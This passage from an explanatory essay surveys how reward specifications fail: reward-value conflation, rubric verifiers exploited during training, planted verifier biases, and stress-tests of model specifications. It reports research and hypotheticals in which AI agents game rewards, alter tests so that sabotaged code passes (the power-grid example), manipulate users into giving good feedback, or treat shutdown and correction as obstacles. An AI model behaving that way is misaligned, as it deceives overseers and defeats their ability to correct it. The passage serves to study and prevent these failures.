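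At each step the agent can move or stay. A move from the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the agent remains where it is. A move from the middle state always reaches the goal, but the agent can also stay there indefinitely. Its task is to maximise average reward per step.

Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/50$, so the agent waits 50 steps on average in the common state. A full cycle takes 52 steps on average and earns $20 - 1 = 19$ points. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the middle state a reward of 1 instead of −1, because reaching that state is a good sign.

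| What the agent does | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps moving | 19/52 ≈ 0.37 | 21/52 ≈ 0.40 |
| Stays in the middle state | −1 | 1 |

An agent that optimises the proxy stays in the middle state forever, which is the worst it could do. The proxy still scores the goal far above the other two states, so anyone who checked the scores state by state would probably approve of them. But the agent can collect the goal's 20 points only once in 52 steps, while it can collect the middle state's single point at every step. Any proxy reward above about 0.39 for the middle state is enough to keep the agent there.

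Marklund and colleagues define the error in terms of *value*. The value $V_*(s)$ of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible, minus what it would earn on average over the same time. In the example, the middle state leads to 19 points in two steps, in which the agent would earn 0.73 on average, so it is worth 18.27 more than the common state. The goal is worth 19.63 more. A proxy $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if

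$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants only allow for a change of scale. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation, with 1 meaning that the proxy is simply the value. By this definition the proxy in the example has moved only about 10% of the way from reward to value, and 7.3% would have been enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent ends up stuck in the middle state if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

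They also prove that ordinary learning from comparisons can produce this error in its most extreme form. Suppose a person compares two very short clips that begin in the same state and end in different ones. She considers what she expects to happen next, so her choice depends on the values of the two final states. The standard Bradley–Terry method assumes that she judged only the reward within each clip, so it treats the difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.

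In the example, this would give the middle state a reward of 18.27 at every step. With a wait of 50 steps, the agent gets stuck for any $M$ above about 1.02. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to cause severe misalignment too. The same values would have been harmless in a shaping potential, because what is added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves.

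Something similar seems to happen in practice. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and others trained agents on learned rewards for Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent went back and forth below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him.

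These games share two features with the three-state world. The real goal is hard or impossible to reach again, and there is a promising state that the agent can occupy any number of times. Clearing a table has both features, because the robot can finish the job only once per meal but can hold a plate over the sink all evening. If the owner has been choosing clips in which a plate is close to the sink, the reward model may reward the robot for every second it keeps the plate there.

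The theorems cover only idealised cases, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real systems. The error is also not inherent in comparisons, because a learning method that allowed for what people expect to happen next could in principle separate means from ends. That method would need a good model of people's expectations, which were false in the slippery-ground experiment by Shaheen and colleagues. Better software might therefore remove part of the difficulty without extra work by the judges, but the part that comes from their beliefs would remain. With the standard method, short clips save effort at first, but an engineer later has to spend some of it finding the resulting error.

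### Correcting the reward during training

Since nobody can anticipate every fault, another option is to keep changing the reward as faults appear. David Silver and Richard Sutton propose this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 book chapter. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards built from measurable quantities such as exam results, costs or heart rate. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

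Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use their reports to adjust the combination. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measurable signals below it. They argue that a little human data could then direct a great deal of independent learning, which amounts to claiming that the specification burden can shrink. In a podcast, Silver applied the idea to the story of an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He said an agent that noticed people's distress would change its reward long before that happened, but that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

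In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) grants that correcting rewards by trial and error works well today, but argues that it would fail for sufficiently capable agents. An agent that plans well enough will treat the prospect of being switched off or changed as another obstacle to plan around. Later corrections also can't undo some actions, such as the agent copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function.

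His main objection is that a clever method of choosing between combinations of signals doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous when a powerful agent optimises it. For example, an agent could raise a step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or improve her measured fitness by forcing her to exercise.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest a partial answer, which is to treat the user's feedback as the single overall objective and the combination of signals as a means to it. Byrnes replies that the agent could then score highest by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving good feedback. Shorter goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour, would give the agent less reason to do so, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

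One reader of the post suggested, more hopefully, that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before agents can become extremely capable, so the tools would exist by the time anyone needed them. Byrnes answered that developers could probably train cheating out of systems like o3 by ordinary trial and error, but that this would be weak evidence about agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning. He doesn't apply his argument to current language models, which he thinks get most of their tendencies from human writing.

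Nobody has tested the proposal on the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues support a modest version of it, because correcting the reward between rounds did help. But a corrected reward was often not enough to repair a policy that had already gone wrong. Their small models were not resisting correction, and the researchers could always restore the original policy. Resetting the policy of an agent acting in the world would not undo what it had already done.

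Correction also depends on someone noticing the fault. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* imagines a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward is based on the number of outages and on periodic simulator tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could easily patch either fault once they knew about it. But until a blackout occurred, the operators would see fewer outages and clean test results, so any feedback they gave would be positive.

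## Rubrics graded by language models

Developers use rubrics to train language models on open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, because everything it rewards is a written criterion with a weight, while a reward model is a neural network and nobody can directly read what it rewards.

An author usually writes a separate rubric for each prompt. The verifier, usually another language model, gives the response a yes or no on each criterion. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward $R$ is the share of the total weight that the response earns. If a criterion describes a fault, the response earns the weight by avoiding it. In a common training method, the model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, often 16, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

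Suppose the table's owner writes three criteria. The robot puts the dishes in the sink, stacks the good plates and throws away all the paper, including the crossword.

| Criterion | Weight | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The dishes are in the sink and the good plates lie flat | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The rubbish is in the bin | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The half-finished crossword is still on the table | 2 | 0 | 0 |
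| **Score** | | **0.4** | **0.8** |

The lenient verifier gives full credit for meeting half of the first criterion, which doubles the score to 0.8. A robot that also laid the plates flat would get the same score, so training wouldn't reward the extra step. A strict verifier fixes this, but if the owner had forgotten to list the crossword, it would still give full marks to a robot that handled the dishes properly and threw the crossword away.

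Real rubrics are longer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because correcting too fast is risky.

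With the weights from their training runs, an answer can earn up to 5.3 points on that rubric. By a simple calculation, an answer that recommended all 780 units at once could still earn 1.7 of them for using the right formula and quoting the patient's data correctly, because a weighted average lets correct details make up for a dangerous mistake.

Gunjal and colleagues also had the verifier read the whole rubric and give the response one rating from 1 to 10, instead of calculating a score from weighted criteria. This worked best overall. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the score (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them). Rubric writers may therefore not need to choose exact weights, although a single rating is harder to audit.

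### Who writes the criteria

Rubrics take a lot of expert time to write. The best-known set belongs to HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Rahul Arora and colleagues published in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and involved 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Gunjal and colleagues put the number of criteria at about 48,000, which is nearly ten per conversation and more than 180 per physician. For each task in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, one expert drafted the rubric, another improved it and a third gave it a final review.

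Writing rubrics takes less time when criteria are reused. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, starts with a shared rubric for each professional role. Each task's rubric inherits 60–70% of its criteria from the shared one, which cut the estimated time per task from about four hours to about 35 minutes. Reuse again amortises the work, here because tasks within a profession have a lot in common.

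Language models can also write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria as the standard.

| Source of the training rubrics | Test score |
|---|---:|
| Physicians | 34.8% |
| Language model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |

The rubrics that the model wrote with a reference answer did as well as the physicians' rubrics. But someone has to supply that answer, so part of the specification has moved from the criteria into the answer. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, graded responses in both training and the main tests, so the trained model may have earned some of its score by exploiting the grader's mistakes.

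*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap on a harder test. It used 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looked better, for example because it was longer or more neatly formatted. Seven language models picked the better response 47–60% of the time using criteria they wrote themselves, and 73–85% of the time using criteria from human annotators, who had seen only the prompt.

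More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 of its own rubrics than with four, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with two human criteria per prompt. The rubric-generating methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion.

One prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human criteria reward a response that asks for the rate. The model's criteria check the calculation, so they favour a response that assumes 3% and penalise the one that asks. They omit something the user needed but had not put into words.

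Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that are hard to judge, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts. Their models also date from early 2026 or before, and automatic rubric writers have improved since. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) report scores that align 9% better with those from expert rubrics than the scores from the best earlier automatic method. Their program tests draft criteria on sample responses, adds what the draft missed and removes shallow criteria.

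*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used human work in another form, as text that experts had already written. A language model wrote rubrics for sections of research papers, and at first a model's writing scored 4.2 points higher than the experts'. A second model then looked at where the ratings had gone wrong and revised the instructions for writing rubrics. After five rounds, the experts led by 2.76 points on papers held back from the tuning. Nobody had to write new criteria, because the experts' text supplied the information. But the tuned rubrics wrongly rewarded writers for fitting a miniature paper into every section.

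### How far physicians agree

Experts can still disagree when quality is broken into yes-or-no criteria. HealthBench's creators had 186 of the physicians check responses against 34 widely shared criteria, producing 60,896 judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had only two graders.

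The benchmark's creators reported that physicians agreed with each other 55–75% of the time, and that models agreed with physicians at rates in the same range. Their verifier, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against the physicians on macro-F1, which averages accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 for perfect agreement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707.

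Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly help, because differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that an author could address. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. But these flaws in the prompt explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

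Physicians also disagree about whether implying a detail counts as stating it. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, some of the sharpest differences between two groups of physicians involved plausible responses that left a required detail implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A verifier must decide whether such a response meets the criterion, even though its human examiners disagree.

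### When the verifier is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates a verifier's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. If $Q$ is the real quality of a response on the same scale as the reward, the total error is

$$R_{\text{verifier}} - Q = (R_{\text{verifier}} - R_{\text{panel}}) + (R_{\text{panel}} - Q).$$

The panel is three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that apply the same rubric as the verifier, so the first bracket is verifier failure. The second is mainly what the rubric leaves out, plus any mistakes the panel makes.

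The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated how much of that new credit the panel unanimously rejected.

| | Weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
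| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly gave credit, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Verdicts that wrongly gave credit, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credit the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credit the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

On ordinary medical responses, the weak verifier wrongly gave credit in about one in ten verdicts. By the end of training, about two thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved. The error rate measured beforehand was a poor predictor of this because training had concentrated on the cases the verifier got wrong. The undeserved share rose by about 25 points for both the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. With the strong verifier, it stayed roughly level.

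HealthBench scores, which were not used in training, followed the same pattern. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, whereas the strong verifier preserved nearly all of the gain.

The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits, which fell into three groups of similar size:

- *Partial compound* (36.0%). The criterion requires several things and the verifier accepts some of them, as with the stacked plates.
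- *Implicit as explicit* (34.6%). The verifier credits a claim that the response never makes but that a reader could infer, or accepts a recommendation without the reason the criterion asks for.
- *Imprecise verification* (29.4%). The response mentions the right topic, or a related idea, without making the required claim.

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. That suggests the errors come from the task of checking criteria more than from any one model. An author could prevent many of the partial-compound errors by doing a little more work to split the criteria. If the owner had listed the plates separately, the verifier could not have overlooked them by accepting the dishes. Zhang and colleagues required their annotators to write one requirement per criterion.

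The panel is an imperfect standard. Measured against verdicts from medical and science experts, its members scored 0.79–0.81 on macro-F1, about the same as the strong verifier (0.80) and above the weak one (0.75–0.76). Some of the credit the panel rejected in the strong verifier's runs may therefore have been debatable. The weak verifier's shortfall is clearer because it also agreed less with the experts.

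### When the rubric is incomplete

In the medical run with the strong verifier, the same panel then compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---:|---:|
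| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, which the rubrics' heavy weighting towards inclusion may have encouraged.

A developer who uses a second rubric, such as HealthBench, as an independent check can miss the same problem. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, but the panel, judging without a rubric, rated its answers to those questions slightly lower overall than the original model's. The physicians' criteria also put most of their weight (76.1%) on inclusion.

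The judges without a rubric still had instructions to rate completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and to pay special attention to false claims. These instructions are a short specification, and they included conciseness, which the rubrics barely mentioned. Because the judges were models, the study doesn't establish which answers patients or physicians would prefer.

Still, one general instruction revealed a decline that about 26 specific criteria per prompt did not. It was also much less work to write, since the same instruction applied to every prompt. Developers could add its five qualities to the training reward, but they would then need another independent check.

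### Biases planted in a verifier

Real verifiers have many biases at once, and nobody knows them all. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases. One judge scored each response by the rubric, and another added a 0.5 bonus whenever it detected a chosen feature. They tested four features on two tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model and compared the results with training without a planted bias.

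| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Exploitation began at step | Test score afterwards |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Following instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| | A particular layout | 301 | 27.3 |
| | Praising its own answer | 478 | 23.7 |
| | Blessing phrases | Never | – |
| Health advice | None | – | 47.4 |
| | Blessing phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
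| | Praising its own answer | 460 | 36.1 |
| | A particular layout | Never | – |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instruction test and 42.8 on the health test. Both scores fell well below these levels when training exploited the grader's bias toward self-praise. This bias was the most harmful, and training exploited it last on each task, so a short trial run would have missed it.

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often a feature already appeared in good responses. When a feature tended to accompany success, training reinforced it along with the useful behaviour. Self-praise was more common in poor responses early on, so it took longer to spread. The model also adopted the required layout more slowly once exploitation began, because the layout was harder to produce. When asked directly, the model managed it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the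 other features.

The model never exploited two of the eight planted biases during training, although each offered unearned reward. This is evidence against the premise that optimisation finds every mistake, at least within a limited run. The researchers suspect that the features were too rare in those tasks for the model to come across them, and that longer training might have changed the result.

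They also built an agent that reads training logs and tries to find where exploitation starts, without being given the bias they had planted. Its best version missed the reference step by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. The agent could do some of the tedious checking, but it doesn't repair the reward. The researchers tested it only on runs with a single bias, whereas a real run may have several that are hard to separate.

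### Verifiers that are harder to fool

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tried to leave less to the verifier's judgement. Their tasks involve questions about images, and many criteria have a definite answer, such as a number or a time. For these, a language model only copies the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. The language model never sees the target, so it can't copy that instead. It doesn't see the image either, so it can't solve the problem itself and credit the response with its own solution. Where no program can check a criterion, the language model judges it from text alone.

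Their scoring also separates essential criteria from additional ones. A response that fails an essential criterion scores zero, however well it does on the rest. Under that rule, a response that recommends all 780 units of bicarbonate would score zero instead of about a third.

Trained this way on three different datasets, a model averaged 77.7% to 78.2% over 15 benchmarks, up from 73.5% before training. Rewarding only the correctness of the final answer gave 76.4% to 77.4%. That comparison didn't include an ordinary rubric reward, so the effect of the precautions can only be isolated in a separate audit with deliberately bad responses.

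| Verifier | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit when the final answer is missing | Undeserved credit for responses built to fool it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With all precautions | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With the hidden information visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses is almost the same in every row, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no reason to take the precautions. They help, but the best version still gives undeserved credit to nearly a fifth of the responses designed to fool it.

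Another precaution is to change the reward at every step by leaving out a random half or so of the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the familiar over-optimisation curve with rubrics, in which a stronger judge's score rose and then fell while the training verifier's kept rising. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. Dropout slowed the decline because no trick was rewarded every time, but it did not stop it.

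*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to decide when to stop training without using a panel. The researchers have the trained model write responses with the rubric in view, then measure the probability it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak verifier's score kept rising to the end or nearly so. However, this signal tracks how well the model meets the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is incomplete.

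Better verification mostly costs money. The stronger judge that Yang and colleagues used is at least 20 times as expensive as the training verifier, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. Basic verification can be very cheap, however. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about \$12 on the verifier for a small training run. The run's settings imply that it graded 12,800 responses, at roughly a tenth of a cent each. By comparison, Wen and colleagues paid people at least a dollar per judgement.

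### What a better verifier leaves to the author

A stronger verifier can be used with every rubric, so building one saves work for many authors. It also reduced the harm from incomplete rubrics. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality, made without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

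If the listed criteria don't mention a crossword, a verifier that keeps to them can't penalise a robot for throwing it away. Yu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, in which language models write the rubrics before training starts. If a rubric omits a necessary step of reasoning, accurate checking against that rubric doesn't correct the omission.

Criteria about faults seem especially hard to delegate. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls that a language model had written, the trained model's score didn't change. They suggest that writing a useful pitfall requires foreseeing how the model will go wrong, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. An author can list the facts a good answer contains, but not all the ways an answer can mislead. Faults are easier to list after watching a trained model make them, but the author then has to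 return to the rubric after each round of training.

The author also has to decide which failures should rule out a response, whatever its other strengths. Even with human criteria, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes recognised that a response failed a requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Yu and colleagues' rule for essential criteria would prevent this, provided someone marks the right criteria as essential. Some of these decisions apply to many prompts. Almost every answer requires deciding how much accuracy or brevity to give up for completeness, and an author who settles this separately in each rubric repeats the same work thousands of times.

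## Constitutions and model specifications

Developers can settle trade-offs like these once, for every prompt, by writing a constitution and training the model to follow it. A *model specification* is a similar document, often with more detailed rules. For the table-clearing robot, one principle against throwing away anything the owner might still want could replace separate criteria for crosswords, receipts and half-read letters. The principle works only if the model already knows a lot about what people tend to want.

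### How a document becomes behaviour

In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, a method in which a model, instead of people, judges which answers are harmful. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps.

1. Developers start with a model trained to follow instructions, even harmful ones.
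2. The model answers a wide range of harmful requests.
3. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one principle, drawn at random from the constitution.
4. The original model rewrites the answer. Steps 3 and 4 repeat a fixed number of times, with a new principle each time.
5. Developers train a new model on the rewritten answers, together with some ordinary helpful ones.
6. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle.
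7. Reinforcement learning then uses these choices as it would use human comparisons.

Suppose someone asks a model for a cruel message to send to a former partner, and the model writes one. It then criticizes its draft under a principle against encouraging harm, noting that the message is meant to hurt. In the second draft, it offers to help the person write down what went wrong without sending it.

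People write the principles and check the finished model, but they don't compare harmful answers by hand, which saves a great deal of judging. The risk of over-optimisation remains, because the choices in step 6 still train a reward model. The steps also never weigh principles against each other, because they draw only one at a time. One comparison may reward helpfulness and the next caution, even when the two conflict.

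In rule-based rewards, a 2024 method from OpenAI, developers break a specification into yes-or-no statements, such as "the answer contains profanity", and turn the results into a score, much as a rubric does. In *deliberative alignment*, also from 2024, they train a model to reason through the text of a safety specification before it answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) credits deliberative alignment with better results on adversarial tests and fewer needless refusals.

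Showing a model some principles can do much less. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rank 16 values, then put each model's ranking into its instructions and gave it moral dilemmas. The ranking often failed to bring the model's choices closer to its stated values, and in many cases, including all the Claude models tested, the choices moved further away.

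### Two documents in use

Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude both to generate training data and to rank responses (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). The version published in January 2026 is more than 35,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite such a document before Anthropic released it, and that Anthropic confirmed it was part of the model's training. The text had clearly affected the model, but reciting a principle doesn't guarantee following it.

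Most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out factors for Claude to weigh. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgement instead of a rigid checklist, and tries to explain its reasons so that Claude can apply them where no rule fits. It also sets a few *hard constraints* for things Claude should never do, such as helping to make biological weapons. The document covers Anthropic's main general-purpose models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

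OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. Each instruction has one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. A model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because a hard safety rule outranks the request. It should generally agree to insult a user who asks for a comic roast, because the policy against abuse is only a default.

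The Model Spec also leaves room for judgement. It lists considerations for an agent to balance when acting on someone's behalf, such as avoiding irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises while still getting the task done quickly. A robot following that advice would hesitate longer before putting a plate in the bin than in the sink, since it can take the plate back out of the sink.

OpenAI considered whether a capable model could manage with an instruction as short as "be helpful and safe". It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but can't determine which trade-offs to make between values. A short instruction would also give the public nothing specific to dispute.

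Some of the detail turned out to be unnecessary. The Model Spec once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, and OpenAI says newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision removed outdated guidance written for models that did not reason before answering. Nobody has to supply that guidance any more, so this part of the burden has shrunk. However, since September 2025 OpenAI has added guidance on autonomous agents, teenage users and emotional reliance on chatbots, which has increased the burden in those areas.

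### Rules and standards

Lawmakers also have to choose between exact rules and general standards. A speed limit is a rule, because drivers know in advance what it requires. A duty to drive safely is a standard, because someone has to decide in each case what it requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

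Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 per case to apply. The totals for $n$ cases are $1{,}000 + n$ and $100 + 10n$, which are equal when $n = 900/9 = 100$.

| Cases | Rule | Standard |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1,010 | 200 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,100 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 100,100 |

The number $n$ counts only the cases that a particular rule covers, so the fact that a popular chatbot has far more than 100 conversations a day does not necessarily mean its developers should write rules for everything. A rule about half-finished crosswords might apply a few times a year, and an author would need thousands of such rules to cover everything an owner might want to keep.

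The cost per case also depends on the interpreter. A language model can read a principle cheaply, so most of the cost of a standard is the harm from misjudging it. In the example, suppose that applying either text costs 1 and that the model misjudges the standard in 1% of cases, at a cost of 900 each time. These errors add 9 per case, which brings the standard's cost to the original 10. If a better model errs in only 0.1% of cases, the extra cost falls to 0.9, and the rule becomes cheaper only after 1,000 cases. Better interpreters therefore make it sensible to write fewer rules. Anthropic's first reason for relying on judgement, that Claude is highly capable, fits this calculation.

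The calculation assumes that the rule is always right, but real rules aren't. If the owner tells her robot never to throw away paper with handwriting on it, the robot will keep last month's shopping list and throw away a printed concert ticket. A standard could get both right. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) compares AI designers to the parties to a contract, who also can't foresee every circumstance. It recommends standards because people can adapt a shared understanding of them to new situations.

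Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A long document can consist mostly of standards, as Anthropic's constitution does, so its length doesn't show how much it leaves to the interpreter. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out what it requires. If that holds for models too, vague principles should produce more varied behaviour.

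### Stress-testing a specification

Zhang and colleagues looked for this variation on a large scale. They started from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user has to address a company's board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50%. An assistant can do what the user asks or protect the business from a bad decision.

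After removing close duplicates, the researchers had over 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged markedly in more than 70,000.

The twelve models come from companies with different aims, so their divergence alone doesn't show that any document is faulty. Five OpenAI models that share one specification provide stronger evidence. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given the whole Model Spec and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied with it. An answer failed if it violated the specification or if its compliance was unclear.

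| Scenarios (1,000 of each) | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least, even though one might expect very different answers to include at least one acceptable one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the fault often lies in the specification's text. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

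The three judges often disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of the time. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers, while the other two flagged about 36% each. Judges who flagged answers at random at the average rate would agree about 52% of the time. The actual average of 72% is 42% of the way from 52% to perfect agreement, which matches the reported *kappa*, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.42. Two developers who used the same document but trained their models on different judges' verdicts would therefore produce somewhat different behaviour.

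The examples that Zhang and colleagues examined show three kinds of fault, which need different repairs.

- **Contradiction.** The specification told models to assume the user's best intentions and also to avoid causing harm. When a request had both a legitimate research use and a risk that the specification didn't list, helping broke one principle and refusing broke the other. Someone has to decide which principle should win.
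- **Ambiguity.** A parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one containing no false statements. One judge accepted it because everything in it was correct. Another rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it unreliable. The author could settle this with a definition or an example.
- **Lack of detail.** A user in danger wanted instructions for making a weapon from household items. All the models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the more useful ones.

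Some failures may come from training instead of the specification's text. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between two of the specification's principles, being accurate and presenting any point of view. But the specification already included a similar example, in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral objections. The models may have failed to apply that example.

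Zhang and colleagues tested the April 2025 version. OpenAI's release notes list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The September revision put root rules above system instructions, which had previously had equal authority. It also changed how models should refuse, to make refusals more helpful, which addresses the kind of gap in the weapon example. The August 2026 revision clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI also retired four of the five tested models from ChatGPT in February 2026 and planned to retire the fifth, o3, that August. OpenAI's own tests show broad improvements in compliance over time, though measuring older models against newer policies slightly exaggerates the gain.

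The figures therefore describe an old document and old models. The test is still useful, because it finds unclear passages without anyone having to think of the cases. People then have to decide what those passages should mean.

### How far readings of one rule vary

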